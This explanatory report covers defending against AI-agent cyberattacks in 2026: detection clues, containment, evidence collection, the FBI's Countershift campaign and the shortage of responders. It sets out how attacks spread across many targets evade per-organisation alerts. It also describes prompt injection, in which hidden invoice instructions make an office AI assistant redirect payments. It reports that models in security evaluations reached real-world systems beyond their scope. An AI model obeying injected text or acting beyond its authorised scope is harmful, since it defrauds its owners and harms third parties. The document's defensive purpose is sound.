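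The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the 24 November alert that CISA recommends, gives advice on defending against these frameworks and mentions a drawback for attackers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC considers the frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC added that this "may not always be the case if future frameworks prioritise stealth".

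According to Faisal's account of the alert, the frameworks are noisy because they generate a lot of traffic and try every address, setting and credential they find. This thoroughness also helps them find weaknesses that organisations have forgotten, so attackers can't remove the noise without making the tools less useful.

How much speed attackers would have to give up to avoid detection depends on the number of targets. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 requests to find a way into one organisation. At 200 requests a minute it would finish in five minutes, and at one a minute it would need almost 17 hours, which gives defenders far more time. But an attacker with 1,000 targets could send one request a minute to each and still make 1,000 a minute in total. Each victim would see a slow attack, but the attacker would lose no overall speed. The trade-off between speed and stealth may therefore be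 weaker for broad campaigns than the NCSC's warning implies, and a quieter framework might not need a better AI model.

These attacks may be harder to detect than they appear, because the NCSC can judge only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported, which leaves out any quiet intrusions. Even a noisy attack can succeed if nobody is watching. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. People still have to read many of the alerts, including those that arrive at night.

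### What one organisation can see

A large attack can be conspicuous in total but barely noticeable at each victim. Microsoft reported on 21 October that the attack on more than 2,250 tenants made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Kapko's figures suggest this may be the peak rate of the earlier password guessing, but it still illustrates the pattern.

If an attacker makes *R* attempts a minute and spreads them evenly over *N* organisations, each one sees *R*/*N*. With *R* at 2,900, the result changes a great deal as *N* grows:

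| Number of organisations | Attempts a minute at each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,900 |
| 8 | 363 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 2,250 | 1.3 |

Almost any alert for bursts should go off when an attack has eight targets, but with 2,250 targets, each organisation sees one login attempt about every 47 seconds. An employee who has forgotten a password could easily match that rate. An alert set at 20 attempts a minute would never go off at any of these organisations.

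The real attack may have been even less visible to some customers. Storm-0940 had credentials for applications that the tenants already trusted, so it might have needed only one sign-in to get into each tenant. At 2,900 attempts a minute, the group could have tried every tenant once in 47 seconds, leaving one new line in each log. Counting attempts would not detect such an intrusion. A customer would have to notice that its backup application had signed in from a new address or had begun changing administrators' roles, which a backup product has little reason to do.

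Kapko quotes Microsoft as calling the rate "a pace that leaves defenders with little time to detect and respond". For a single tenant, though, a lack of evidence may have been as much of a problem as a lack of time.

A cloud provider can see when the same addresses sign in to thousands of customers' tenants. A security company with many clients can see this on a smaller scale, which is how Huntress found sign-ins from the attackers' servers at more than 1,000 tenants. The number of tenants alone isn't suspicious, because a backup product with thousands of customers signs in to thousands of tenants on an ordinary day. The provider has to notice that the sign-ins come from new addresses or arrive at a different rate. The provider also can't see servers in a customer's own building, and it may not know whether the customer has approved a change.

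### How agents behave

Organisations that lack this wider view can use clues that the FBI has collected from victims' reports and its own investigations. The FBI's 5 December announcement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), describes how AI agents generally behave and the traces that ARTEX may leave.

The behavioural clues are quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered credentials. A simple script that receives an error usually repeats the same request or moves on to the next item. An agent can read the error and send a corrected request a few seconds later. A skilled person can do this too, but seldom that fast and never for ten hours without a break. So defenders should look at both how the request changed and how soon the new one followed.

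Defenders usually need two logs to detect the use of new credentials. Suppose the file server's log shows that someone opened an old maintenance file at 02:14:05, and the login system's log shows the password from that file in use at 02:14:09. Either event could be innocent, but few people read a file, find a password and try it within four seconds. Defenders can also plant a false password where no employee would need to look and set an alert for any attempt to use it. Baldur Security's test, in which decoys misled ARTEX, suggests that agents would often try such a password.

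Attackers can't easily get rid of these behaviours. A framework works by acting, reading the result and trying again, and attackers use it because it does this quickly. They can add delays, but an agent that stopped learning from errors would be little better than a scanner. The same behaviours should also help defenders detect frameworks they have never heard of. The NCSC remarked that "different tools come and go" and named RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon, none of which is in CISA's alert.

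Behaviour is also weaker evidence because legitimate software can act similarly. A phone app may retry a failed request at once, and an automatic installation system may use a new password seconds after creating it. AI coding assistants routinely read error messages and try again. Context usually helps to distinguish legitimate software from an intrusion. For example, rapid corrections are normal on a developer's test server but much harder to explain on a payroll system at 3 a.m.

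Victims cannot see some of an attacker's preparation. The FBI found that attackers had used public records of website security certificates, which can reveal many of an organisation's web addresses. Anyone can search these records without contacting the organisation, so the organisation has nothing to detect until the agent tries one of the addresses.

### The word "artex" and 102 addresses

ARTEX may put its own name in the user agent, the label a program sends to a website to identify itself. The FBI's announcement gives the example "artex-auth-pentest". The name may also appear in file names, sometimes with sequential numbers. The FBI adds that new account names may appear within seconds, but this is another behavioural clue and does not depend on ARTEX's name.

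The word "artex" is easy to search for, and few ordinary programs would contain it, so finding it is good evidence that somebody ran the tool. It doesn't identify the attacker, because Microsoft has named six groups that use ARTEX. Not finding the word proves very little, since it is easy to change and some public copies of ARTEX already have different names. The FBI warns that attackers may alter the user agent after their first look at a target, so the earliest log entries may be the most useful.

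Attackers may replace the user agent label with something reassuring. The FBI has seen user agents that contain copied domain names and words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". An analyst might mistake these for signs of a planned test, but the sender can write anything in that field. If nobody has arranged a test, such a label makes the traffic more suspicious.

The announcement also lists internet addresses that the FBI connects with attacks, 102 of them according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). These addresses go out of date faster than the other clues because cloud companies reassign addresses from one customer to another. An address that an attacker used in October might belong to an online shop in December. Attackers also guessed passwords through proxies, which are computers that pass on other people's traffic, so they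 can change the address a victim sees without moving their own equipment.

The FBI recommends investigating an address before blocking it and comparing it with current network records or other intelligence. An organisation that automatically blocks every listed address may cut off a customer or supplier while the attacker continues from another one.

The list is probably more useful for searching old logs than for blocking new traffic. If a company finds a connection from October, it matters less that the address has since been reassigned. The FBI does not give dates for individual addresses, so the company should also check what the visitor did. One refused connection may mean nothing, but a successful sign-in followed by a change of permissions needs urgent attention. The search is possible only if the logs still exist, and some cloud services delete sign-in records after a week or a month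 unless the customer pays for longer storage or copies them elsewhere. This is another reason to follow CISA's advice on logs.

### When the agents belong to a tester

The FBI also encourages organisations to test their own networks with automated tools. These tests will produce many of the same signs as an intrusion, including bursts of requests, quick corrections and immediate use of any password the agents find. If the testers use ARTEX, the word "artex" may also appear. The traffic alone cannot reliably show whether the owner has given permission.

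The monitoring team therefore needs to know about the test from another source. Before the test starts, the testers can give the team the dates, the addresses and accounts the testers will use, and the phone number of someone who can stop the test. The team should label alerts caused by the test but keep them switched on, because a real attack may happen at the same time. If an organisation wants to find out whether its staff will notice an attack without a warning, a manager outside the team can hold the details instead and step in before anyone shuts down an important system.

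A test of this kind can also improve detection. The organisation can compare the testers' record of when they took each step with its own logs. It may find that the first alert came after 40 minutes, or that the agents moved through a part of the network that sends no logs to the SIEM.

Tests can also reach the wrong systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A company whose systems they entered could not have distinguished this from a criminal attack. It would have been right to respond as if it were one, because a developer's permission to test its own model does not extend to other people's computers. A monitoring team that can't quickly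 confirm that its own organisation ordered the activity should assume it is dealing with an attacker.

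## Containing an attack and recovering from it

CISA advises organisations to decide in advance what to disconnect when they suspect an attack, and who may disconnect it. In its alert, the agency tells them to write and rehearse response plans, give named people the authority to act, and practise collecting evidence.

### Plans for four kinds of incident

CISA wants plans for responding to compromised identities, abused programming interfaces, exposed passwords or keys, and attacks on public-facing systems. It does not describe the plans, but they have to differ because staff need to switch off something different in each case.

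If attackers exploit a flaw in a public-facing system, such as a website or remote-access gateway, staff can usually disconnect the system, then install any missing update and look for anything the attackers left behind.

If attackers take over an identity, changing its password may not lock them out, because a device that has already logged in can often stay logged in. Staff also have to end those sessions and check for new credentials and changed administrator roles, such as those Storm-0940 left in some ConnectWise customers' tenants.

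An application programming interface (API) lets programs request data or actions from one another. Attackers can abuse an API to do things they aren't authorized to do, for example because it doesn't check who sent a request or because a genuine token carries more permissions than intended. There may be no infected computer to isolate, so the plan has to explain how to revoke the token or switch off the API, and which partners will then lose service.

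When a password or key leaks, staff have to cancel it, and every program that uses it stops working until somebody supplies a new one. Staff therefore need a list of those programs. An organisation that has never replaced a key probably has no such list, and it is much better to discover this in a rehearsal than during an attack.

### Authority to act

CISA tells organisations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". Preapproval lets a technician on the night shift disconnect the payroll server without waiting for a manager's permission. Testing shows staff before an attack what else would stop working, such as door locks controlled by the same server.

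Harry Thomas of Frenos gave Zurier the example of a small water utility, where the person who receives an alert at 2 a.m. may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Someone who has never considered that question shouldn't be expected to answer it well in ten minutes. With a tested plan, they would know, for instance, that they can take the billing system offline at any hour but must call the plant manager before disconnecting the pump controls.

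Staff need the authority to stop a service as much as the technical knowledge to do it, because junior staff may hesitate if they expect blame for a false alarm. In a joint statement, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged business and government leaders to "empower cyber leaders with authority". CISA's advice extends that authority further down the organisation, to whoever is responsible for each system.

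### Automatic containment

Under CISA's guidance, a person carries out containment actions that managers approved earlier. The FBI's December announcement goes further, recommending that organisations automate "core containment actions", such as revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems. Staff review what happened afterwards and decide what else to do.

Many organisations already use a simple form of automatic containment, since most login systems lock an account after too many wrong passwords. Such lockouts occurred during Storm-0940's failed password guessing, although they may also have kept some account owners from logging in.

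Automatic containment does not need AI either. A fixed rule can isolate a laptop whenever its security software detects a known password-stealing program. AI might help with less obvious cases. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence* lists faster response and recovery among the possible benefits, provided that organisations use AI safely. But the British agency's David Chismon warned that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Organisations would therefore do better to start with fixed rules.

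The FBI had been more cautious a few days earlier. In a video for the Countershift campaign, Brett Leatherman, the head of its Cyber Division, said organisations should decide which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). The December announcement does not repeat the exception for essential services. The bureau is unlikely to have dropped it in less than a week, so organisations should probably read the two together.

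### Illustration: one hour against one minute

The numbers in this illustration are invented, except for the three-hour figure, which roughly matches the fastest known ARTEX intrusions. Greig reports that Canadian officials have also dealt with incidents that lasted less than three hours.

Suppose an intruder will gain privileged access 180 minutes after starting, and an alert goes off after 30. In one organisation, a person needs an hour to read the alert, judge it and disconnect the compromised account. In another, software does this one minute after the alert. The table also includes a faster attack, in which a thief copies a customer database within ten minutes of starting.

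| Attack | Alert | Person acts | Software acts | Who is in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access at 180 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 31 minutes | Both |
| Theft complete at 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 31 minutes | Neither |
| Theft complete at 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 62 minutes | 3 minutes | Software only |

Containment succeeds only if *D* + *R* is less than *T*, where *D* is the time until detection, *R* is the time needed to respond and *T* is the time at which the damage is done. In the three-hour intrusion, the person could take almost 150 minutes to respond and still prevent privileged access. But the slower response gives the intruder an hour after the alert to read files with an ordinary account or create a second way in, compared with a minute in the other organisation.

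The hour also depends on somebody watching. If an alert arrives at 11 p.m. on a Saturday and nobody reads it until 8 a.m., whoever responds is more than six hours too late. For an organisation with no night staff, this delay is probably a better argument for automatic containment than the speed of AI agents.

In the ten-minute theft, if the alert takes half an hour, automatic containment could stop the thief from using the account again, but the thief would already have copied the database. Faster detection would protect only part of the data. If the thief copies it at a steady rate from the beginning, software that acts after three minutes will save about 70 per cent of it. Limiting how much one account can read would help more in this case than any further reduction in response time.

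### False alarms and deliberate shutdowns

A person might recognise a burst of traffic as the monthly backup, but a fixed rule would isolate the backup server. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the system. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the additional loss that an immediate response would prevent, and *C* the cost of isolating the system by mistake. In a real attack a person would isolate the system eventually, so *C* counts only when the alarm is false. On average, automatic isolation is worthwhile when

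*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If wrongly isolating an office laptop would cost $200 in lost work, and responding immediately to a real attack would save $20,000, the organisation should isolate the laptop automatically when more than about 1 per cent of such alerts are real. For a server that controls a water utility's pumps, both figures might be $200,000, so at least half the alerts would have to be real. Money is a poor measure of the harm when a hospital or water plant stops working, so the people in charge may reasonably insist on a human decision regardless of this calculation.

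Attackers can also trigger automatic responses on purpose. An intruder who wants to disrupt a company might act conspicuously on an important server so that the company's own software disconnects the server. Account lockouts have always had this weakness, because anyone who knows an employee's username can enter wrong passwords until the account locks. Agents could do this to thousands of accounts. An attacker might also cause a shutdown in one office to distract staff while stealing data from another.

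Organisations can reduce this risk by limiting what the software may do. For instance, they could let it isolate up to five computers an hour and require a person's approval for any more. They could also have it block accounts for only 30 minutes unless somebody extends the block, so that a mistaken block made overnight expires without anyone having to notice it. But these limits would also slow the response to a real, fast-spreading attack.

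The containment software also needs protection, because an intruder who took over a program that can disable any account could lock out the defenders. It is one of the non-human identities that the FBI tells organisations to restrict. It should have permission to cut off accounts and systems, but not to read their contents or create new accounts.

### An organisation's own AI tools

Attackers can also misdirect an organisation's own AI tools by hiding instructions in emails or invoices, and the FBI gives separate advice on this. This works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the document as the same kind of text, so it can process a sentence in the document as an instruction.

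An AI office assistant that reads invoices and prepares payments might follow a hidden instruction in one invoice to send the money to a different bank account. The attacker would not need to break into a computer or steal a password, because the assistant already has access to the payment system. There would be no signs of an automated intrusion, such as a burst of failed logins.

The FBI wants such tools "architecturally barred" from making payments, modifying records or changing system settings unless a person approves. Building the restriction into the system by giving the assistant no permission to pay is safer than instructing it never to pay anyone without asking, because a hidden instruction might override that one. The assistant can still prepare a payment, but a separate program releases the money only after an employee has approved it from the employee's own account.

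Human approval works only if people check what they are approving. An employee who approves 200 payments a day will soon approve them without reading. The approver also needs to see the original invoice and the supplier's bank details on file, because a misdirected assistant may produce a misleading summary. An organisation could allow small payments to existing accounts after a quick check and require a phone call to the supplier whenever bank details change.

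The FBI's three examples don't cover data leaks, which are a serious risk. An assistant that can read confidential files and send emails could leak data without paying anyone, altering a record or changing a setting. Organisations that follow the FBI's list should therefore also restrict what their AI tools can send to outsiders.

This advice can conflict with the FBI's recommendation on automatic containment. A security tool that uses AI to read logs is reading outside material, because attackers choose some of the text in those logs. A reassuring label such as "security-scan" might mislead a model as well as a tired analyst. Isolating a server changes system settings, so under the FBI's rule such a tool should not isolate one without human approval. Organisations can avoid the conflict by leaving automatic containment to fixed rules that respond to measurable events, and using the AI tool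 to advise the people who review those events.

CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) have also published guidance on AI agents at work, jointly with agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes these agents as systems that plan, decide and act without a person stepping in. The FBI's rule limits that independence where a mistake would be serious.

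### Collecting evidence

CISA tells organisations to practise collecting four kinds of evidence. *Memory captures* are copies of a computer's working memory, which may include a running program that the intruder never saved to disk. *Disk images* are complete copies of a drive. *Support bundles* are packages of logs and settings that many products can produce for their manufacturer's technicians, and they may be the only evidence available from a firewall or remote-access gateway. The fourth kind is individual *files*, such as a program the intruder left behind.

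Containment can destroy evidence. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, so it is usually better to disconnect it from the network and leave it running until somebody has copied that memory. Some cloud services replace a faulty server within minutes and delete the old one, along with any evidence on it. An organisation that isolates systems automatically should therefore have the same software save a copy of each system first, or at least prevent its deletion.

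Staff also need evidence to recover. If the logs show that an intruder got in on 3 November, staff can rebuild a server from a backup made on 1 November, but a backup from 10 November may contain the intruder's programs. If nobody knows the date, they may have to rebuild everything from scratch. The records also show which credentials the intruder saw. Without them, staff have to replace every credential or guess which ones to replace.

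Practising how to copy memory matters because the method varies by product, and staff may need a password or a licence they don't have. CISA advises organisations to check the process for each of their main systems. A company can do this in an afternoon by picking a server and timing how long it takes to copy its memory. An outside investigator would do the job better, but may not arrive for days.

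### Canada's precautionary shutdowns

An organisation can disconnect a system before anyone breaks in, although containment normally begins after an attack. On 30 November the Canadian government warned that it might take some public web pages and services offline while it installed security updates. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), the government had detected unauthorised activity on its networks over several weeks, apparently by attackers using AI-enabled tools.

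Canada had taken federal websites offline before. In October, AI-assisted research revealed the flaws in PHP, which about 70 per cent of the world's websites depend on, and some federal sites were still offline on 22 October while staff applied updates (Morrison, 2026, *Some government websites still down in response to security risk*). Several European governments also took websites offline. Once a flaw is public, attackers can try it on every site that hasn't installed the update, but they can't reach a site that is offline. CISA's alert likewise advises organisations to consider removing a system if they can't patch it right away.

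Canadian government bodies shut down two other systems. The foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export permit system on 25 November, shut the system down and restored it the following Saturday (Percival, *Canada's AI cyberattack warning*, 2026). The breach affected about 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents. The armed forces took their recruitment portal offline because of suspicious activity, and the Canadian cyber agency said no data was lost (BNN Bloomberg, *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks*, 2026).

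The agency did not say whether an intruder had got into the portal, so it is unclear whether the quick shutdown protected the recruitment data. Shutting the portal down was reasonable either way, because most applicants to the armed forces can wait a few days. Exporters with goods at a port can't wait as easily, and a tax or benefits system would be even harder to switch off.

Organisations that cannot stop their services need another way to keep them running. Digital Watch's *Canada's cyber resilience plan targets AI-driven threats to critical infrastructure* describes CIREN, a Canadian programme that encourages companies in sectors such as energy, telecommunications and water to prepare for isolating critical systems for long periods, operating independently and rebuilding after a major incident. For example, a water plant might need staff who can run the pumps by hand. A written plan does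 not replace these skills, which are lost when experienced operators retire.

### Countershift

The FBI's Countershift campaign runs until 1 March 2027. All 55 of the bureau's field offices are taking part, with expertise from CISA and the NSA, and the campaign is open to everyone from large companies to small shops, utilities, police departments and county governments, according to Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*. It has six steps:

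1. *Defend at machine speed.* Organisations decide in advance who can act in an emergency, check after a warning that their protection covers every affected system, and cut off attackers who take over an account.
2. *Secure machine identities.* They find out what each password or key used by software can reach, and how to shut it off if somebody steals it.
3. *Secure the software you trust.* They check updates before installing them and prepare to remove a harmful one quickly.
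4. *Secure and harness AI.* They put security controls on their AI systems.
5. *Verify who gets access.* They guard against attackers who pose as job applicants, employees or suppliers, often with the help of AI, to get a real account.
6. *Operate through disruption.* They prepare other ways to keep working during an attack.

The fifth step covers a case that CISA's alert leaves out, in which the attacker is given a genuine account. An attacker can get one by persuading a help desk to reset an employee's password or by being hired for a remote job. Phishing-resistant logins would not stop that person, because the organisation itself hands over the credentials.

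Caputo describes the first step as using AI to stop automated break-ins, whereas Constantin writes mostly about authority and preparation. An organisation can do most of what Constantin lists without an AI security product. It would be a pity if small organisations skipped the step because they thought they had to buy one.

John Strand of Black Hills Information Security has seen several such campaigns and thinks that "usually very little comes from them", because they reach people who already agree. In *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026), Strand calls the recommendations solid but says that funding for towns that can't afford to carry them out would make a difference. He has some hope that the FBI's involvement will bring this campaign more attention. It is too early to judge the results, because the campaign had been running for less than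 a week when the FBI published its December announcement.

### Reporting an incident

Countershift also aims to put victims in contact with the FBI's cyber teams sooner. Leatherman asks organisations that suspect an intrusion to contact their local field office or report it on the Internet Crime Complaint Center's website, and says that earlier reports let the FBI warn others sooner (Otto, 2026, *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*).

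In its poster on cyber response, the FBI advises victims to save logs and samples of any malicious software, and to keep in touch with the bureau after the first report. The bureau can share information with the private firm the victim hires. Reporting before the investigation is complete makes sense because early details, such as the attackers' addresses, lose value within days.

Much of the benefit of reporting an attack goes to other organisations. Thomas told Zurier that if the FBI sees the same thing at three companies, the fourth should hear about it "while there's still time to act". Some victims don't report because they would bear the effort and perhaps the embarrassment, while their competitors get the warning. Tim Starks of CyberScoop has reported Leatherman's concern that companies share too little because they misunderstand what the FBI does with their data.

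Warnings about attacks by AI agents help only if they arrive quickly. Storm-0940 tried to compromise ConnectWise's customers within days, so a warning that took two weeks would have reached most of the targets too late. The FBI has not said how long it takes on average to turn a report into a warning.

### The shortage of responders

The FBI does not repair systems, so most victims without their own specialists need a private firm. In October, many of these firms ran out of staff. Guy Segal, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Sygnia, told Reuters in a story carried by Claims Journal that his company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan, and most reported a sharp rise in breaches.

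The number of incidents explains only part of the shortage. Sophos handled about as many in October as a year earlier but billed 23 per cent more hours, which suggests that each case took more work. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports Troy Bettencourt of Palo Alto Networks as saying that investigations one consultant could once have handled now need between five and 20 people. He was probably thinking of the larger cases, since Sophos's figures show a much smaller increase. If such growth were typical, demand for staff would multiply even without more attacks. Even Palo Alto's subcontractors had no spare capacity.

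False alarms also take up experts' time. After the PHP flaws became public, a team at the security company Armadin spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed attack methods, many of which didn't work. That left the team less time to help customers with actual intruders.

Some firms had a calmer October. Huntress saw the same number of incidents as a year earlier, and Rapid7 saw more minor intrusions but no increase in severe ones. A victim that one firm rejects may therefore find another, though a fast intrusion does not leave time to call around. An organisation that already has a contract is probably better off, because overloaded firms tend to turn away new customers first.

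A company that agrees to pay a ransom can still have to wait to recover. Segal described an American company that agreed to pay a ransomware gang, but the gang said it was "too busy currently" and would return when it had capacity. A company with working backups would not have needed to wait for the gang.

Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens want the federal government to help pay for regional teams of responders and for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. Sharing makes sense for a rural hospital or a water utility, which may need an expert only once in several years. But the regional teams would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists that Sygnia and Palo Alto already compete for. Strand expects pay to rise sharply in the coming months and hopes employers will hire more people straight from college. Those recruits will need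 training before they can lead an investigation, so they are unlikely to relieve the shortage this winter.
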